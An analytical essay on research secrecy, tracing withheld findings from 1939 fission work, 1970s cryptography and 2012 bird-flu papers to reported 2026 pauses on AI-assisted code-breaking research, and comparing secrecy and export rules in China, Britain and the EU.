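| Cryptography, 2026 | The NSA, according to unnamed sources | Details of weaknesses and, reportedly, further research | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Since October at Anthropic, according to one source |

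### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had already assigned a patent on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was measuring the neutrons, and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish what they found.

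Joliot's group published its first result in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar measurements from Columbia University and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of the month, Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to formally propose delaying publication, and British physicists were willing to join. The Paris group replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported related work. Scientific credit and a belief in open science probably also influenced their decision. The Columbia papers then came out, and on April 22 the Paris group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Two days later, two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

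One refusal had been enough to end the agreement, and Joliot paid no price for it. No government had asked him for anything.

A second attempt to withhold fission research worked much better. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of a new element, a step on the way to plutonium, and British colleagues protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at a scientific advisory body called the National Research Council, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission. A committee read them and asked the authors to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived so that its authors would still get credit after the war. Louis Turner of Princeton submitted a paper in May 1940 on making bomb material from ordinary uranium, and *Physical Review* did not print it until 1946.

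This arrangement removed one of the main reasons for refusing. There were also fewer people to persuade, because Germany had conquered France, and most of the remaining researchers outside Germany and the Soviet Union worked in Britain or the United States. By 1942 these researchers were joining the bomb project, and government secrecy rules replaced Breit's committee.

The best-known benefit of withholding research concerns graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Fermi's measurement might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much withholding it mattered, since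 another German physicist had identified the impurity problem and the army also considered cost.

The halt in publication also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and was surprised that Western physicists didn't respond. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. Papers on fission had stopped, and the leading researchers had apparently stopped publishing altogether. Flerov concluded, without help from spies, that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter was at most one cause of the Soviet program, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

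### Cryptography, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line, and three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical system based on similar ideas. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn the IEEE, an engineers' society, that papers at its upcoming conference might break export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own.

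The letter still had some effect. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months while its lawyers studied the question. Hellman, who was never prosecuted, presented his students' work at the conference himself. Stanford's lawyers had advised him to do so because a tenured professor could better withstand a prosecution.

In the spring of 1978 the government tried to compel secrecy. The patent office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order on his device within about two months. The order on Nicolai's scrambler lasted until October.

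The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought academics' cooperation. In a rare public speech in January 1979, he warned of the dangers of open cryptography research and invited academics to talk. In February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a small committee would hear disagreements, but neither authors nor journals would have to comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

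The NSA had meanwhile sought influence over research funding. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, learned that the National Science Foundation would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He objected because he worried about the conditions the NSA might attach, and the foundation funded the work after all. If the NSA had won, a professor who relied on its grants would have found it much harder to decline the manuscript review.

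Researchers could ignore the review, and many did. In 1989, Xerox did withhold a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle because the NSA objected to publication, but the review still failed. Someone who had received a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the virus might become able to spread between mammals. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the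 conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

The board had no legal power over the journals. The journals were willing to cooperate if the government created a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government could not do so in time. One obstacle was export law. By agreeing to withhold the methods, the researchers could have lost the exclusion for fundamental research and needed licenses to share the methods abroad. Some of the countries with the most bird flu would then have had to wait for information about it.

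In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization advised full publication after a delay. In late March the American board reviewed revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier also had to get an export license from the Dutch government, and applied under protest. Both papers were published by the end of June. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta before the board saw his paper, so redaction might have come too late to keep them secret.

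A promise to stop the research itself lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause on such experiments and later extended it to a year. The field was small, its leaders signed the pledge, and most of them depended on a few public funders who were deciding what to do next.

Those funders then changed the rules. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, and in February 2013 the US health department added a review of certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. This moved control from the finished paper to the grant application, which a government can reject without censoring anyone. A government has no such control over an AI company that pays for its own research.

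### From open publication to withheld findings, 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks found by its Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering because it should withstand quantum computers. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack targeted AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, in a version shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It improved on the best known method by a factor of 200 to 800 but remains completely impractical. Each result cost about $100,000 in computing.

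Neither attack threatened a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the government and industry advance copies of both papers, and then published them with code that carries out the HAWK attack. It also asked how researchers should react if a model found flaws with immediate real-world effects.

Concern grew in October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, some of the world's leading cryptographers worried about what further progress might break. The laboratories had already been talking privately with the government. VandeHei reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

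The public learned of the new findings on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. (SI is the government's abbreviation for super intelligence.) They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, one of the three, issued its own notice that day describing "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). They may differ because the NSA was addressing the people who run national security systems, which often hold information that must stay secret for decades.

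Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. On December 5 the companies published their joint statement, and the White House promoted it along with a statement from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) quote an unnamed official who told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

The joint statement confirms that the companies are withholding their methods after consulting the government, but the seriousness of the weaknesses is much harder to check. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) points out that the companies named no algorithm, and that their assurance about NIST's new post-quantum standards is their own assessment. NIST has said it assessed the results Anthropic reported, which Reviery takes to mean the published papers. One of those, which Anthropic released on November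 30, describes a theoretical attack on certain schemes based on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards. The companies describe this attack as unrelated to the withheld findings.

### The reported pauses

The evidence that research stopped is weaker than the evidence that findings were withheld. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned pausing research in the joint statement.

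The evidence is best for OpenAI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that the outlet had seen an internal message and that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment. The message is good evidence that OpenAI restricted the work, but Chen could have done so out of his own caution rather than at a government's request.

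The New York Times connected the restriction to the NSA on December 3. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later, Reuters reported that Google was also affected. In the version carried by Geo News, two unnamed sources say Google's cryptography research has effectively been stopped since November, and one says Anthropic has been on hold since October. The Next Web repeated the story without independently verifying it (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

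The administration probably did ask for a pause. VandeHei's sources agree that it did, and no company has denied it. Three news organizations reported the request, though those organizations may have relied on some of the same people. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied.

How much work stopped is less certain. Anthropic published its November 30 papers during its supposed pause. It may have finished the research before October, or the pause may cover only some kinds of work. The joint statement also describes testing models' cryptographic abilities as something the companies currently do.

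No company is known to have refused, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened to one that did. Clayton's statement of December 5 suggests that the administration expected compliance. He called it "critical" that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". A company that has promised the White House to behave responsibly will find it awkward to turn down the NSA, even if the promise has no legal force. Anthropic in particular had reason to be careful, because the June export order was still recent.

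### The NSA's proposals and its denial

The Reuters sources also described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers.

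Only the customer limits have any confirmation. The companies wrote in the joint statement that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They didn't say whether the NSA had asked for the safeguards, and they have commercial and legal reasons to add them anyway.

A first look is close to what the study group recommended in 1981, but under that scheme an author could publish without showing the NSA anything. If companies were required to give the government a first look, it would need a law or other authority to enforce the requirement. The agency would probably find it simplest to require clearances by contract, because existing law gives it no obvious way to demand them for mathematics that a company pays for itself.

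The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said it was working with the companies to protect their technology and people from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" them, and that the collaboration would let the companies develop that technology "at full speed with confidence".

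The NSA denied a broader claim than the one the newspapers had made. As quoted, it did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause cryptography research or whether it was considering the three rules. It could sincerely believe that AI is advancing at full speed even if a few dozen people have stopped working on ciphers. The agency did not immediately answer Reuters' request for further comment.

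### The dispute over who should decide

Sam Altman defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. He said that how to conduct such work was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". His remark is the closest thing to public confirmation that the government has claimed this decision for itself. He conceded the point even though his company remains free, on paper, to ignore a request.

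There is a good argument for giving the government some role, because the NSA can judge which military systems depend on a weak cipher and how long they will take to replace, which a company can't easily do. But this supports consulting the agency before publication, as Anthropic did in July, more than it supports giving the agency control over who may do the research.

Security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. He is probably right in the long run. A pause might still allow time to replace weak ciphers, if foreign laboratories are slower. The pause also delays American laboratories. Anthropic had lost nearly two months by early December, according to one of the Reuters sources.

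*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that people who discover a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But it objects to slowing discovery itself, because cryptography becomes trustworthy only when people have tried hard to break it. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

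HAWK is a good example of what she means. If its weakness had come to light after governments and companies adopted it, they would have had to replace it at great expense. The NSA is now urging operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, so this is a bad time to stop the most capable code-breaking models from testing it. A narrower request could cover only research on attacks against the old ciphers, although a technique that works on one kind of cipher may help with the other.

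In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports are correct, both companies had already slowed their own research at the government's request. Either they disagreed with the pause and could say so only indirectly, or they didn't regard it as slowing legitimate research.

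Others distrust the NSA because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a Washington technology policy institute, recalls two precedents. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Later the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Giving the NSA a right to see findings first would revive this suspicion, since the agency could use a flaw against foreign targets before anyone fixed it. A fixed deadline for telling the maintainers of the affected systems would answer much of the objection, but none of the reports mentions one.

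On November 30 the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside experts assessing Anthropic's published papers, suggested a way to share more without publishing attacks. It urged the leading laboratories to disclose "what they tried, which systems resisted attack", and how much effort each attempt took, as Reviery reports. This would be very useful to engineers choosing a replacement cipher, but a hostile intelligence service might also use it to look for widely used ciphers missing from the list, much as Flerov noticed the missing papers on fission.

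## Secrecy rules in China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

When American laboratories pause a line of research, laboratories abroad can continue unless their own governments stop them. The Chinese government has broader powers to stop research than the American government. British law mostly punishes people who pass secrets to foreign states. The European Union has common export rules but leaves secrecy to its 27 member states.

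### Chinese state secrets and work secrets

China's revised State Secrets Law took effect on May 1, 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, has been designated through legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. The law covers science and technology, among other fields. Authorized government bodies and other organizations designate secrets, usually for at most 10, 20 or 30 years depending on the level of secrecy.

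Unlike the American order on classification, China's definition of a state secret doesn't require the government to own, produce or control the information. Under a 2015 regulation, individuals whose completed work meets the criteria for a scientific secret must protect it and submit it to the provincial science department for designation. A training method that uses fewer chips could therefore become a state secret in Hangzhou even if investors paid for it. An official would still have to designate it, so it wouldn't be secret from the moment it was created.

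The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the law. These are matters, other than state secrets, that an organization produces or obtains while performing its functions and whose disclosure would have "certain adverse effects". The law leaves the details to separate rules. A private company's own research doesn't obviously fit this definition, but a regulator's file on the company's unreleased model might. A researcher who had seen the regulator's conclusions would find it hard to tell what was safe to repeat, because almost any embarrassing fact could have some adverse effect.

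For software flaws, China already has a compulsory version of the first look that the NSA is reportedly considering. Since September 2021, manufacturers have had two days to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before a fix exists, or give unpublished details to any foreigner except the manufacturer. These rules cover network products, so a proof about a cipher's mathematics may fall outside them.

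### The export catalogue

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a license. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue and so gained a say in the sale.

On October 16, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until November 15, and no final version is known. State news agency reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) write in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the draft would, for example, ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a license to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

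Whether a model can be exported may also depend on its training data. *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, says that a model trained on China's "core data" could not be exported, whatever its size, and that one trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a license.

The ministry's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, but letting the customer use it through an app or a programming interface does not. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote use in June. If it had applied the ministry's test, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers.

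### Open-weight releases

The draft is lenient toward open-weight models. Developers would get an automatic license to release AI technology openly, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open releases or academic papers. But an automatic license presumably wouldn't cover prohibited technology, which could become a serious problem for open releases because a strong general-purpose model can write malicious code. The ministry says in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that most entries have specific technical thresholds. The effect on open releases depends largely on how officials apply those thresholds to general-purpose models.

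In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they sell them abroad, license them to foreign users or pass control of them to a foreign owner. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice similar to the American is-informed letter.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, registered within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval. The Chinese financial news service 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) says the companies completed registration, which is closer to the announcement's wording. It adds that MiniMax's registration covers some models the company has yet to release. So even a system that lets every model through gives the ministry advance notice of new models, and officials could later replace the automatic license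 with a case-by-case decision.

Chinese officials have considered stricter rules than those in the October draft. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the talks also covered unreleased models.

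Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's endorsement of open source that same month, since Xi had also called for security and control. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. The draft fits that view, because it permits open releases but also creates the means to stop them.

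DeepSeek has meanwhile set limits of its own. Under a policy it published on December 3, it tests models without the safeguards that protect its online service, because those safeguards don't travel with the weights. It then sorts each model into one of three tiers in each area of risk, as the business reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains:

- If a model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may release the weights after a standard safety assessment.
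- If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the best closed models, DeepSeek must analyze the risks further, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
- If it matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin of safety.

This is company policy, and DeepSeek can change it. 刘 doubts that such promises will always survive a conflict with commercial interests.

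### Travel limits and the sale of Manus

China controls AI specialists more strictly than model weights. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg reporting based on unnamed sources. Since September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips.

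The State Secrets Law already requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The reported limits also affect private employees who may never have handled such secrets. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a separate rule that took effect on September 15 allows exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that might threaten industrial or technological security. An engineer could therefore lose the right to travel before any court considers the case.

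Published weights let foreigners use a finished model but don't give them its engineers' knowledge of how to train the next one. A government therefore has a reason to keep engineers at home even if it lets companies release the weights.

Beijing is also trying to stop whole companies from being sold to foreign buyers. InternetUA reports that the Chinese government made Meta undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The October registration rule would give officials earlier warning of such a sale if the company held listed technology in China.

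### The United Kingdom

British patent secrecy works much like the American system. Under the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can issue a secrecy direction, which forbids publication of an application if publishing it might harm national security or public safety. The government must reconsider a national security direction within nine months of the application and at least once a year after that. Inventors who disobey can face two years in prison. The government decides whether to pay compensation. As in the United States, a laboratory that never applies for a patent avoids these rules.

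The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 made it an offense, punishable by up to life in prison, to obtain or disclose "protected information" for a purpose harmful to the country and with a link to a foreign power. Information can count as protected without an official marking if someone could reasonably be expected to restrict access to it to protect the country's safety or interests.

A second offense, obtaining or disclosing trade secrets without authority for a foreign power, carries up to 14 years in prison. An AI laboratory's weights and unpublished training methods would probably qualify as trade secrets. But the owner of a trade secret can consent to its disclosure, so the offense protects the laboratory against theft without stopping it from publishing.

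Britain also vets foreign postgraduates and researchers through the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Many of them must get a certificate before working on subjects that could help develop advanced weapons, including some areas of AI. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. The scheme does not restrict what a project publishes.

Ministers can also block transfers of technology under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. They first used this power in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. By contrast, the Export Control Act 2002 bars controls on ordinary scientific communication or publication unless they are necessary and go no further than needed.

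British courts are more willing than American ones to stop a paper before it appears. In 2013 Volkswagen sued over confidential information and persuaded the High Court to block a paper by researchers in Birmingham and the Netherlands on the cipher in a widely used car immobilizer. The paper came out two years later with one sentence removed. The government was not involved, but the case shows that a British judge will stop cryptography research from being published when it might help criminals.

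### The European Union

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and no member has to share information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Secrecy laws therefore differ from one member to another. Germany's criminal code defines a state secret by its content, as knowledge open to only a few people that must stay hidden from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to the country's external security. That definition could in principle cover a private laboratory's discovery. France designates restricted zones inside sensitive laboratories, and the laboratories need government approval before they admit a new researcher to these zones.

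The EU and its member states share responsibility for export control. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common list of controlled items, but national authorities issue the licenses. The regulation covers sending technology abroad electronically, and exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, meaning research not mainly directed at a practical aim. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so explaining a listed method to a Chinese colleague in Munich doesn't normally require a license, while emailing it to Beijing does.

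The exemption for basic research is narrower than it sounds. When the Dutch government required an export license for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, his employer challenged the requirement. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. AI research would often face the same difficulty, since a better way to train models has an obvious practical use.

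A Dutch court was more protective of researchers in 2008, when the chip maker NXP tried to stop Radboud University from publishing flaws in a chip used in transit cards. The judge allowed publication on free-speech grounds and reasoned that any damage came from selling a flawed chip.

The EU's AI Act mostly requires disclosure to regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document them, assess their risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, and to ask only for what they strictly need. This duty applies to regulators, so developers can still publish their own work. The act exempts models built solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A member state could therefore run secret tests for its own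 intelligence service without following the act.

### What one country can achieve alone

The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Who decides | Does it reach privately funded research? | Where a researcher can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state secrets | Authorized government bodies and organizations | Yes | Organizations can object to the secrecy authorities; individuals have no clear route |
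| Chinese export catalogue | The commerce and science ministries | Yes, for listed technologies | Administrative review or a lawsuit, on paper |
| British secrecy directions | The patent office and ministers | Yes, once the inventor applies for a patent | Judicial review; the usual patent appeal is excluded |
| British vetting of researchers | The Foreign Office | Yes, in listed subjects | A request to reconsider, then judicial review |
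| EU dual-use rules | National licensing authorities | Yes, outside basic research and public information | National courts |
| EU members' secrecy laws | Each national government | Depends on the country | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights |

If the American pause on code-breaking research holds, laboratories elsewhere could still look for the same weaknesses. A British company with no government contract or patent application could probably publish what it found. A Chinese company might have to report its finding to the state, which could keep it secret and use it. The American pause therefore makes it more likely that the next company to find a weakness will be under a government that won't disclose it.

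A country acting alone has more control over people and companies within its reach than over research methods. China can stop an engineer from boarding a plane, and it undid the sale of Manus after the company had moved abroad, but it can't stop an American laboratory from finding the engineer's method independently. Weights are even harder to contain once any country allows their release. DeepSeek's lowest tier depends on the strongest open-weight model available anywhere, so a rival's release can loosen DeepSeek's limits without making its models safer.

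Restrictions in one country also provoke restrictions in others. The Chinese ministry defended its draft by pointing out that all major economies control exports of these technologies, and AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for coordinating dual-use controls, is poorly suited to AI because China isn't a member and Russia, a member, can block new entries. The United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but neither measure is known to commit them to withholding the same research.

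## The argument that secrecy protects

Rivals often catch up, but a government may still gain something by making them wait. The case for withholding a piece of AI research rests on four premises:

1. Publishing the result would materially help a rival or an attacker.
2. They wouldn't soon find or steal it anyway.
3. Defenders will use the time gained.
4. The benefit is larger than what openness would have given defenders.

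A result can therefore be dangerous and still not be worth hiding. All four premises are plausible for a software flaw that a company can fix in weeks. They are harder to defend for a general method of training better models, because there is no flaw to fix.

### What publication gives an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Of the many types he distinguishes, three matter most for AI research. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. Model weights also fall into this category. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public, which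 saves an enemy from searching for the most harmful ones.

Even a warning that leaves out the method, like the government's December 2 notice about weak cryptography, can create an idea hazard. Visible secrecy also attracts attention, as it did when Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Bostrom aimed only to catalogue such harms and did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

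Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to do part of that weighing by asking whether a publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For a given result, a major intelligence agency may be above this zone and an ordinary fraudster below it.

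Which groups benefit depends on what the laboratory publishes. A scientific insight helps strong groups that narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it from the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train a model. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the weights of a model that is good at hacking, which a criminal gang could use immediately, and weaker for a theorem that takes years of study to understand.

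Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. The researchers who built Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news so that it could be studied, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that remained were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, because if everyone relies on it, nobody holds back. They want each researcher to ask what decision he or she would like the whole field to make. That is a good question for a scientific community setting its own norms, but it is less useful for a government, which can't make laboratories in other countries follow its answer.

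### How long the secret would last

The current gap between open-weight and closed models suggests that most capabilities stay exclusive for months, not years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, before the release of Kimi's weights, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

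These figures compare publicly available models. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so rivals are further behind than the figures suggest. The figures also don't measure how quickly a rival could repeat a particular discovery.

Open-weight models also show that a small team can repeat a result. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version the same year, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

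Theft can end a secret even sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from such cases that key ideas would leak at a similar rate even from AI laboratories as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

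The Soviet Union still needed four years to test its own bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A shortage of chips could similarly slow a rival that stole a training method, but it would do little to slow one that stole model weights or a proof.

Bostrom suggests that secrets may also leak faster as the leader pulls further ahead. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster won't lengthen its lead, and both sides will reach more destructive weapons sooner. He has not measured this effect, but the possibility is a reason not to count on secrecy to protect a lead gained by racing.

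Secrets would last longer if rival governments agreed to stop the same research and could check that the others had stopped. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state could probably not conceal an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because of the scale required. Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis finding that about half of the technical innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, can supply. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

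Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so developers must test some of them on large models, where inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the work. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban, including automated reviews of training code, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. But whistleblowers have to know about a project, and a hidden data center could run with very few people once AI systems can do most of the research.

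A ban on looking for weaknesses in ciphers would be especially hard to verify. The attacks Anthropic published in July needed little computing power, and a data center doing such work shows no obvious outward sign of it.

### What a three-month delay is worth

Suppose a laboratory discovers an attack that nobody else will find for three months. If it publishes immediately, attackers can use the method until defenders finish replacing the vulnerable systems. If it tells defenders privately and keeps the method secret, attackers have to wait three months. The table compares a defense that takes two months with one that takes five years.

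| | Two-month defense | Five-year defense |
|---|---|---|
| Months of exposure if the laboratory publishes now | 2 | 60 |
| Months of exposure after a three-month delay | 0 | 57 |
| How much slower secrecy can make the defense before publishing would have been better | 150% | 5% |

The delay removes two months of exposure if the defense takes two months, and three months if it takes five years. If harm builds up steadily, three months without attacks are worth having even when 57 months of danger follow. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as by copying a hospital's patient records, can wait. The delay then prevents the theft in the two-month case but only postpones it in the five-year case.

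The last row is the more serious problem for secrecy. Keeping the method secret can slow the defense, because engineers who don't know the details may protect the wrong systems or underestimate the danger. Secrecy does net harm if it adds more than three months to the work. That would more than double the length of a two-month repair, but it is only a 5 percent slowdown in a five-year program, and a few committees waiting for permission to see a document could cause it.

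In practice, nobody knows in advance how long a defense will take or when a rival will find the attack. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish before a capable adversary gets an equivalent tool and before public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the average number of times a year defenders could finish, λ is the same rate for the adversary, and τ is the length of the secret period in years. If the secret period lasts three months and no adversary can find a substitute, the chance of success is 78 percent when the defense takes two months on average and 5 percent when it takes five years. If the adversary needs three months on average to find a substitute, the chances fall to 55 and 3 percent.

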